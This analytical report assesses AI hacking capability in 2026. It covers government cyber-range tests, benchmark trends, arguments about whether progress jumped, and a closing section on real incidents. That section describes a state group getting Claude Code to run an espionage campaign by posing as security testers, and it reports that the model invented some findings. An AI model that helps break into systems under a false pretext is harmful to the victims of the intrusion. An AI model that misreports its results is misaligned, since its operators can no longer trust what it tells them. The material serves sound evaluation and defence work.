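Raising a model's success rate on each step from 96.3 to 98.4 percent would double the share of attempts it finishes, from 30 to 60 percent. The steps in a real range aren't equally hard, but a small gain in reliability can still look like a large one if people count only finished attacks.

### Mythos Preview on The Last Ones

In March 2026, the NCSC reported that in eighteen months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. None had finished, and a full attempt cost about £65, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a University of Surrey article on national access to AI. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the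 next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Both sides could cite this result. No earlier model had finished the range, and six more steps is a solid gain. But Opus 4.6 already got halfway, which fits Gary Marcus's view that Mythos Preview was an incremental advance. AISI called the model a step up in a field where performance was "already rapidly improving", which seems about right.

AISI also cautioned that The Last Ones had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The lack of a penalty may matter a lot, because the NCSC had found in March that models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. The result therefore showed that Mythos Preview could take over a small, poorly protected network once it was inside.

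Mythos Preview failed to finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which is built around operational technology (the computers that control industrial machinery). It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about how well it can handle industrial systems.

### Two versions of one model

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after the Mythos announcement, and AISI tested it too. gentic.news, an AI news site, reported that GPT-5.5 "matches" Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, and scored 71.4 percent on expert capture-the-flag tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview. (AISI's April figure for Mythos Preview was 73 percent, so the two figures probably come from different tasks or runs.) This was awkward for Anthropic, which was holding back a model that seemed no better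 at hacking than the one OpenAI was selling to the public.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. The post also gives GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones as 3 of 10, without commenting on the earlier figure of 2.

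People who said that GPT-5.5 had caught up with Mythos Preview were therefore comparing it with the older checkpoint. The newer one supported the view that GPT-5.5 was still behind. AISI sensibly concluded that a later version of the same model can change estimates of what the best AI can do, even when nobody announces a new release.

Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95 percent interval, the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent. A model with a true rate of 7 percent would succeed 3 or more times in only about one set of ten attempts in 40, and a model with a true rate of 65 percent would succeed 3 or fewer times about as rarely.

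The change in GPT-5.5's score from 2 to 3 is therefore trivial. Even the gap between 3 and 6 could be luck, since a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time if both checkpoints had the same true success rate. Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger, because that checkpoint completed the range and no earlier model had.

AISI's self-contained tasks no longer did much to measure the limits of these models either. The suite included six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a tight limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit. AISI's estimates of the doubling time are also uncertain because the suite was close to saturated.

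### An open-weight model finishes the range

On July 23, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot had announced a week earlier. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights by July 27. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished it six or seven times in ten. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models.

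Apart from the one completed attack, Kimi K3 did about as well on this range in July as Opus 4.6 had in April. In AISI's internal tests in 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones. AISI later found a narrower gap, but warned that this finding could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. One success in ten attempts shows that an open-weight model can finish the range, but its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

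Kimi K3 was much further behind at exploit development. It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, ahead of the previous best open-weight model's 24 percent. But it didn't reach the last stage, which is running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models reached it on about 20 on average. Fort's small models had also done worst at exploits. A range with weaknesses already in place requires less of that skill, which may be why Kimi K3 could finish one.

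The governments tested the closed models with some safeguards off, to measure the most those models could do. Ordinary customers would run into refusals. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so a criminal might get more use from it than from a more capable model that refuses to help.

### Real products instead of planted flaws

The Last Ones can't show whether a model would find a way in that nobody had prepared. The security firm Irregular tried to measure this with FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each challenge has a goal that the testers can verify, but no one plants a flaw or works out a route beforehand. Some challenges require finding a new flaw, while others can be solved with a known one.

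Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34.

| FrontierCyber tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and Sol's scores barely differ across the first three tiers. Irregular sorted the challenges into tiers by how difficult it expected them to be, and its expectations were evidently a poor guide to how models would perform. The total score is therefore more informative than the scores for separate tiers.

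The test setup also made some of the successes easier. Astra found a new flaw in the JavaScript engine of a common browser and ran its own code there, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox. Another success was narrow in scope. On an up-to-date mobile device, Astra found a way for an app that was allowed only to read text messages to change or delete them.

Irregular concluded that malicious use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. It also wrote that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with OpenAI's "Critical" rating, which depends on success against hardened systems, although the two companies may define "hardened" differently. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the tests and thanked it for its commitment to them, but did not say who paid. That relationship makes the statement about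 hardened targets more believable, because OpenAI had little to gain from it.

Irregular's most interesting result may be that Astra was barely better than Sol at avoiding detection, even though it was better at breaking in. In a set of smaller tests, Astra scored 52 percent on evasion, compared with 51 for Sol. It scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks, up from Sol's 94, and 100 percent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85.

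### Zero Energy

After April, AISI built several harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and took five months to design, build and secure. SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no route that AISI had deliberately left open, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains.

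The network described in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) had three separate Active Directory systems, for corporate, management and research accounts, so that a break-in to one would not automatically open the others. Administrators had a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work, the network signed or encrypted its internal traffic, and security software ran on the machines.

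Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login for it. AISI told the model to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research system and gave no further guidance. The hash is a scrambled version of the password that Windows stores, and an attacker who has it can often log in without the password.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

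| Zero Energy | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Speed and cost both improved by more than half between two models that OpenAI released less than three months apart.

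The models got in by studying cryptography, network protocols and the internals of Windows, forming hypotheses about the protected services, and testing those hypotheses with experiments. When their tools didn't work, they repaired them or built new ones. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges, where a model could make a lot of progress by recognizing familiar weaknesses.

Twelve successes in 12 runs allow a much firmer conclusion than 3 in 10. A model with a true success rate of p would win every time with probability p¹², and

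0.735¹² ≈ 0.025

so the 95 percent interval starts at about 74 percent. For 11 of 11, it starts at about 72. But these figures apply only to this network. If every run exploited the same few weaknesses, 12 successes mainly show that those weaknesses were reliable, much as two flaws produced most of Mythos Preview's 181 Firefox exploits. As a test of hardened networks in general, Zero Energy is one success in one attempt. Even if AISI had picked the network at random from all such networks, that would be compatible with a true rate as low as 2.5 percent.

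### How much the caveats matter

AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), states in its abstract that the models' cyber safeguards were off. This matters for judging what an ordinary customer can do with Astra today, but not for judging whether the ability exists. It will matter less if an open-weight model reaches the same level.

The lack of active defenders is more serious. Security software ran automatically on Zero Energy, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them. GPT-6.2 Astra usually needed more than 15 hours, and GPT-6 Astra needed nearly two days. A company with staff on watch around the clock would have had plenty of time to notice an intrusion, and Irregular's evasion scores suggest that the models' activity might have been detectable.

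But many organizations would have missed it. In August, the American cybersecurity agency CISA described two exercises in which its own staff played the attackers and got into a water facility and a government organization. The water facility quickly detected and blocked them, but the government organization failed to act on its security alerts (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails*). Two exercises with human attackers can't show how often defenders would stop Astra, but they do show that security alerts help only if someone acts on them.

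The third big caveat is that the models had better access than AISI intended. They were supposed to break into the company's outward-facing machines first and work inward, but a mistake in the router's settings let them disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected services directly. Zorz quotes AISI's admission that this worked "without first compromising the external hosts". Zero Energy is therefore weak evidence that Astra can get into a well-protected company from the internet.

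The mistake is also a little embarrassing for defenders, because a specialist firm helped build this network and Britain's national experts helped review it. It still let an attacker bypass the intended entry point. Real companies make such mistakes too, usually on bigger and older networks that fewer experts have checked.

AISI had also turned off Credential Guard because it didn't work well in the simulation. This Windows feature isolates login secrets so that an intruder can't easily copy them. Attackers often use stolen login secrets to move through Windows networks, so turning it off may have made the job noticeably easier. The machines also lacked patches from September 2026 onward, though plenty of real organizations are at least that far behind.

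Other differences between Zero Energy and real companies could have made the attack easier or harder. It was small and had no cloud services, which AISI says is unusual today. It had no employees to trick and none of the forgotten old machines that attackers often use. AISI also thought the model could do better with a bigger budget, better software around it or a human guide.

These caveats limit what Zero Energy shows about real companies, but they don't easily explain why OpenAI's newer models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-5.6 Sol also had no defenders to avoid, and presumably had the same router mistake to exploit, so the newer models had some ability that it lacked. AISI has not yet reported Zero Energy results for any other company's models.

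### Surprise at AISI and advice from the NCSC

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models had solved the range the first time AISI tested them, and that "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Although he said this after the fact, AISI's earlier work supports him. It had spent five months on the range, which would have been a poor use of time if it had expected the first suitable models to solve it. De Zoete gave no date or probability, so his remark shows that AISI's staff underestimated how soon models would solve the range, but not by how much.

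The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". According to KBY Technologies, it advised organizations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install patches within hours. The advice is familiar, but the deadline is much shorter. Reducing exposure also addresses the stage that Zero Energy failed to test properly, because it gives an attacker fewer ways in. The NCSC had helped to review the range, so its alarm shows that the reviewers took the range seriously but does not independently confirm AISI's result.

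### A test that would answer the skeptics

Skeptics of the capability claims have fewer grounds to object after Zero Energy than they had in April. A government body ran the test, nobody planted a route, and an older model failed under what appear to be the same conditions. Skeptics could still reasonably ask how a skilled human team would do on the same network. If good testers with ordinary tools also got in every time within a day or two, Astra's advantage would be mainly price and scale.

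To answer skeptics of rapid harm, AISI would need to test Astra against live defenders who have normal staffing and ordinary tools and don't know when an attack will come. AISI could then measure how far the model gets before someone notices and cuts it off. If Astra still succeeded most of the time, it would be much harder to argue that ordinary defenses will contain the damage. If defenders caught it within an hour, that would be the strongest evidence yet for the skeptics' view.

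The attack should also start from the internet, with the router configured correctly. Martin reported that models from four developers got into real systems during security evaluations in the summer, mostly by basic means. That doesn't show how they would do against a company with basic security measures in place.

Testing on more networks would help more than extra runs on the same one. If different teams built ten hardened and defended networks and a model beat all of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of such networks it can beat would start at about 69 percent, instead of 2.5 percent with one network. Some of the networks should have cloud logins, old machines and simulated employees, to resemble the networks of most companies.

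This would be expensive, and the models might improve before it was ready, as they did while AISI was building Zero Energy. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with monitoring, security software on the machines and real-time response to incidents. Of these three, Zero Energy has only the security software so far.

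## Measured trends and whether 2026 broke them

Zero Energy showed what OpenAI's models could do by December 2026, but not whether they could do it sooner than expected. To judge that, researchers need a measure of hacking ability that they can plot against release dates over several years. Percentage scores work badly because every test has a maximum and the best models keep reaching it. The best-known alternative is the time horizon, which has no maximum in principle.

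### From task times to a horizon

METR developed the method for software work. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, it has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. METR usually collects about four attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary one. For 29 percent of its tasks it has no valid timing and uses an expert's figure instead.
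2. The model attempts each task several times, and software marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. Researchers fit a curve to the results. It gives the probability p that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person t minutes.
4. They find the task length at which the curve crosses 80 percent, or 50 percent.

The curve has this form, where log is the natural logarithm:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

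The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how much the odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At 80 percent the odds are 4 to 1, so

80 percent horizon = 2^((α − log 4) ÷ β)

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies METR's data, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 percent and about 70 minutes at 80 percent. Between these two points on the same curve, task length grows about tenfold, or 3.4 doublings, and the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so each doubling cuts the odds by about a third.

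A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, and according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. A model with a 50 percent horizon of a given length may consistently solve some tasks of that length and consistently fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it solved about a third every time and failed another third every time.

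AISI applies the method to self-contained hacking tasks. It timed experts on just over a third of them and relied on estimates for the rest. It calculated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, would succeed 80 percent of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

If horizons grow exponentially, a doubling time of d months gives

horizon after m months = starting horizon × 2^(m ÷ d)

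With a doubling time of 8 months, 16 minutes grows to about 45 minutes after one year (16 × 2^1.5). With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it grows to about 94 minutes (16 × 2^2.55). After two years, the results are about two hours and more than nine hours, respectively.

### The line AISI had to redraw

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the hacking horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI said it could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

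The 4.7-month estimate doesn't depend on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is much harder to say how far above the trend line the two newest models were.

The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview never failed any of the six longest. With almost no failures on long tasks, the data don't show the task length at which its success rate starts to fall, so horizons of one day and four days fit the results nearly equally well. The lower bound on the horizon is also uncertain. If the six tasks were a random sample of long hacking tasks, a model that could solve only 54 percent of such tasks would still have about a 2.5 percent chance of solving all six (0.54⁶ ≈ 0.025). Repeating the same six tasks adds little information, since a model that can solve a task often solves it every time.

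AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare new models with old ones. Its network tests allow 40 times as many. The limit understates what every model can do, especially recent models, because they gain the most from more tokens. But without it, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

### Other measurements of the same thing

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organization, ran the closest comparison, using 291 hacking tasks with time estimates calibrated by ten offensive security professionals. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes the results in his newsletter (Clark, in *Import AI 452*). The horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, had 50 percent horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines. Both models came out before Mythos Preview, so hacking ability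 may already have been ahead of its trend when Mythos Preview appeared.

Lyptus gave the models two million tokens per task, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. When Lyptus raised the budget to ten million for the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to a summary called *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. At a 5.7-month doubling time, a gain of that size would take about ten months. Part of it may be luck, because the model got a second try only on tasks it had failed. Still, comparing two horizons requires knowing the token budget used for each.

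In July 2025, Peters's *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* applied METR's method to five hacking benchmarks and found a doubling time of about 5 months. Peters, an amateur, described the work as a rough note for his own learning. His doubling time is close to later estimates, but his horizons are much shorter. He put the best models of mid-2025 at 6 minutes with 50 percent success. Growing from 6 minutes to the 3.2 hours Lyptus measured takes five doublings, but only about seven months separate the two sets of models. Differences in the tasks and setup probably explain most of the gap.

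For software engineering, AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80 percent horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Including Mythos Preview shortened that only slightly, to 4 months. This suggests that the model departed less from the trend in programming than in hacking, but METR had measured only an early version and considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest software figures, which include GPT-6 Astra, on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They warned that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR added much longer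 tasks to get these results, and most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

| Estimate | Tasks | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | Hacking | Previous five years | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | Up to November 2025 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Hacking | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
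| Lyptus, 2026 | Hacking | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| METR's data, calculated by AISI, 2026 | Software | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |
| METR, November 2026, reported by Faisal | Software | Up to GPT-6 Astra | 3.6 months |

For hacking, the best recent evidence on Astra is a benchmark score rather than a time horizon. On CyScenarioBench, which tests whether models can carry out long attacks from start to finish, Irregular measured an average success rate of 59 percent for Astra and 27 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI lists 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 36.7 percent for Mythos 5. The best score doubled in the five months after April. Progress clearly didn't pause after Mythos Preview, as it might have if that model had been a one-time jump and the old trend had needed time to catch up. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's attack testing for Project Glasswing, had predicted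 that within a year Mythos would "probably look quite dumb" beside newer models.

AI capabilities in general also show evidence of speeding up. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the interval was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times. If hacking skill comes from general skill at coding and reasoning, as Anthropic says, a general speed-up would make a faster hacking trend more likely than a single outlier model.

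### How far to trust the lines

Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the doubling time less than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger called ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for such errors. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version, while the horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would change the doubling time.

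Changing the tasks can change the estimated doubling time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR switched to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Saturation also makes the newest results more fragile. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one statistical mistake cut recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent and had less effect on older models.

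Nguyen and Fithian found a subtler problem with the standard curve, which assumes that each doubling in task length makes a task harder by the same amount. In METR's data, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so a model's measured horizon can rise quickly through that range with little real improvement. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If AISI's hacking tasks have a similar flat range, its 2025 measurements overstated the speed of progress, because its 80 percent horizons were in that range. But the trend should then have slowed as models moved on to longer tasks, and instead it sped up with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

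Horizons are also a poor guide to how AI performs in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80 percent horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolations were 33 and 41 times too long. His comparison concerns research work, much of which is hard to grade. The gap may be smaller for hacking, since an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, but a 12-hour horizon does not show that a model can carry out a 12-hour attack on a real company.

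### Epoch AI's combined index

Epoch AI measured the 2026 jump without using human times. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, using a modified version of a method it applies to AI in general. In its basic form, the method assumes that a model with ability C gets a score on a benchmark of difficulty D according to

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values of C, D and s that best reproduce all the known scores. This puts models that took different tests on one scale, provided enough of the tests overlap. But the scale has no natural unit. An expert can picture a three-hour task, while a score on the index is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

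Epoch AI therefore converted the gap into time. It drew a straight line through the best scores since early 2025 and compared Mythos Preview with it:

months ahead = (model's score − line's value at release) ÷ line's rise per month

The model's estimated lead over the old trend was about 7 months. On that trend, a model this good would have appeared around November 2026 instead of April. The 90 percent interval is 3 to 13 months, which puts the expected date between July 2026 and May 2027. GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

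Even the low end of the interval puts Mythos Preview ahead of the line, so this is fairly good evidence of a jump. But most of the benchmarks measure exploit development, so the evidence is about that skill. Much of the gain came from four sets of tests, one of which Anthropic designed. Epoch AI's result also isn't independent of the others, because its index includes AISI's hacking puzzles and network ranges, plus scores that Lyptus produced on two benchmarks. If AISI's tests happened to suit Mythos Preview, both AISI's trend and Epoch AI's index would exaggerate the jump.

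### The case that nothing jumped

On June 4, Chris Meserole told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that the latest models did "not reflect a sudden jump in model capability". Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon support. His testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), is the clearest statement of the view that progress in 2026 followed the existing trend. Anthropic, however, had called Mythos Preview "a leap".

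Meserole's numerical evidence is about programming. In early 2025, researchers forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, would rise from about 60 percent to 87 percent by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80 percent at the start of 2026, and Anthropic later reported 93 percent for Mythos. Meserole called that score only slightly above the forecast, but it means Mythos failed 7 percent of the tasks, about half the 13 percent that the forecast implied. Progress was behind the forecast at the start of 2026 and clearly ahead of it within a few months.

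For hacking, he listed examples of AI finding unknown flaws. An AI agent found one in the database program SQLite during a US government contest in summer 2024. Berkeley researchers found 15 of these flaws, called zero-days, in spring 2025, and Google's agent had found about 20 by that August. AI was therefore finding unknown flaws well before April 2026. But these examples don't establish a trend to compare Mythos Preview against, because the groups searched different software with different budgets. If we include Anthropic's count of more than 500 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the total grew about 20-fold in the first year and 25-fold in the next six months. This probably shows that counts of flaws can't settle whether 2026 broke the trend, although taken literally it is a sharp acceleration.

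Newport uses earlier models to make a similar argument. In the 2024 study he cites, GPT-4 exploited 87 percent of the flaws it was given, while GPT-3.5 exploited almost none. Newport credits the study to IBM, but Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois conducted it. They tested only 15 flaws, all publicly known. When they withheld the public description of each flaw, GPT-4's success rate fell to 7 percent.

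Newport acknowledges that the 2024 GPT-4 study tested only known flaws, and he uses Opus 4.6 to show that finding unknown flaws wasn't new either. He is right that neither skill first appeared in Mythos Preview. But the GPT-4 study is a poor guide to how much the skills improved. Building an attack from a published description of a flaw is much easier than taking over a hardened browser, and a model could go from 87 percent to nearly 100 percent on the first task without getting any better at the second.

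### Percentages near a ceiling

Newport argued that Mythos Preview was only an incremental advance, citing its score on CyberGym, which asks a model to crash old versions of programs from a description of the flaw. The failure rate on that test fell by almost half, from 33.4 to 16.9 percent, although the corresponding rise in the score, from 66.6 to 83.1 percent, does sound incremental.

Percentage points become misleading as scores approach the maximum. Suppose each new model halves the failures of the one before. Starting from 50 percent, the scores rise to 75, 87.5 and then 93.75. The gains shrink from 25 points to 12.5 to 6.25, so progress seems to be running out even though failures keep halving. Once scores are in the high nineties, the benchmark is saturated, meaning that a big improvement and a trivial one look the same.

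Failure rates can also mislead, because some tasks may be impossible. Epoch AI found that about 5 percent of CyberGym's descriptions were too vague to identify the right flaw, so it treats 95 percent as a perfect score. It also uses a revised score of 74 percent for Opus 4.6. That revision shrinks the gain to nine points, which supports Newport's argument. But on the tasks that a model could fairly be expected to solve, the failure rate still fell from 22 percent to 12.5 percent, a cut of 43 percent.

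The security firm XBOW found a similar change in its own tests. Mythos Preview missed 42 percent fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55 percent fewer when it could read the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. XBOW reports its comparison with GPT-5.5 as odds, about 11 to 1 for Mythos Preview and 7.5 to 1 for GPT-5.5. These odds convert to 92 and 88 percent, which most readers would consider about equal.

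XBOW also gave skeptics a better argument than the one about points. Mythos Preview was expensive, and GPT-5.5 often matched or beat it for less money when given more time. An attacker with a fixed budget might have gained little from Mythos Preview, even if it was the most capable model per attempt.

### Whether a steady trend can cross a threshold suddenly

People who accept that AI progress was on trend can still argue that the danger arrived abruptly, because steady progress can cross a threshold. Epoch AI makes a similar argument, saying that wide access to Mythos-level models would probably bring a "new regime" in which organizations must patch much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

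METR's curves support this idea less than one might expect. On the curve for Opus 4.6, each doubling of a model's horizon multiplies its odds of success at a given task length by about 1.5. Going from 10 percent success to 90 percent multiplies the odds by 81, which takes nearly 11 doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, that would take more than four years. These are software tasks, and the curve for hacking may be steeper, but averages over many different tasks tend to rise slowly.

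Results are more likely to change suddenly when many of them depend on overcoming the same obstacle. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Opus 4.6 almost never succeeded and Mythos Preview succeeded 72 percent of the time, mainly because it had learned to exploit two particular flaws. Long attacks are similar, because a single step that a model can't do makes the whole attack fail.

Money can produce a threshold as well:

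cost per break-in = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

To use invented numbers, if each attempt costs a criminal $100 and 1 percent succeed, a break-in costs $10,000 on average. If 10 percent succeed, it costs $1,000. If most small businesses are worth about $3,000 to a criminal, nearly all of them become worth attacking at about the same time. If their value ranges from a few hundred dollars to several million, the number of targets grows gradually as the success rate improves. Meserole expects something like this for small water utilities, hospitals and local governments, which skilled attackers used to ignore because they weren't worth the effort.

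A steady trend can bring a sudden danger, depending on how similar the targets are, which no capability benchmark measures. It is also too easy to explain a danger this way afterward, because any rising trend has crossed some threshold. The explanation deserves more weight when someone names the threshold in advance.

### Predictable and still early

Meserole concluded that the new abilities "should not have come as a surprise", and he is right about the general direction. Nine months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Peters had published a doubling time of about 5 months, so The Decoder exaggerated when it wrote that hacking ability was growing "faster than anyone expected".

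Progress can follow a smooth trend and still arrive sooner than people expected if they underestimated how fast the trend was. Someone who in November 2025 trusted AISI's estimate that the horizon doubled every 8 months would have expected it to take about 20 months to grow from 16 minutes to 94. If the true doubling time was 4.7 months, it took 12 months, eight fewer than this person expected.

Even people who know the trend well can underestimate progress. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50 percent software horizon at the end of the year. Extending the trend gave a little under 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and gave an 80 percent chance that the horizon would stay below about 40 hours. By early March, with Opus 4.6 already at roughly 12 hours, she wrote that her forecasts felt "much too conservative"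 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The working week that METR reported in November is about 40 hours, near the top of her range, though METR measured it on different tasks.

If a capability arrived on trend, people could have predicted it, but it may still have come sooner than skeptics expected. Newport and Meserole both pointed to the trend after Anthropic's announcement. To use it to defend the skeptics' foresight, they would need to show that skeptics had projected the same trend forward beforehand.

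## Reported attacks and accidents involving AI agents

Tests and trend lines show what models can do when researchers give them a task. We need incident reports to learn whether anyone has used that ability against a real victim. These reports vary a lot in quality. In some, the AI did nearly everything and several parties agree on what happened, but others rely on one company's account or describe incidents in which the AI hardly mattered.

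### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The company says a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in "a handful" of cases.

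People chose the targets and persuaded Claude to cooperate by posing as security testers. They also had to approve the move from scouting to attacking, the use of stolen logins and the final choice of data to take. Claude did most of the work in between. In one example, it worked for one to four hours and a person reviewed the results in two to ten minutes. In another, it spent two to six hours on a stolen database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes.

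Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. This measures activity, and a model can send thousands of requests while a person makes a few decisions, so the figure barely reflects human choices such as which government agency to attack. People approved the key steps, so the attack was heavily automated but not autonomous. Anthropic also reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting logins that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything.

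Outsiders had little to check because Anthropic named no victims and, as its critics complained, published no technical traces. The attackers mostly used ordinary open-source tools, so there may have been little distinctive malware to publish, but they must have connected from some internet addresses. An FBI notice about AI-enabled attacks in December 2026 listed about 100 such addresses. Anthropic did inform the authorities and affected organizations, who could have contradicted it.

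Anthropic's motives were mixed. Admitting that spies had misused its product was embarrassing, but the company also advised security teams to start using AI for defense. The extent of the damage is unknown, but Claude extracted and sorted private data from some victims, and the operators seem to have passed their access on to other teams.

### The criminals Google caught

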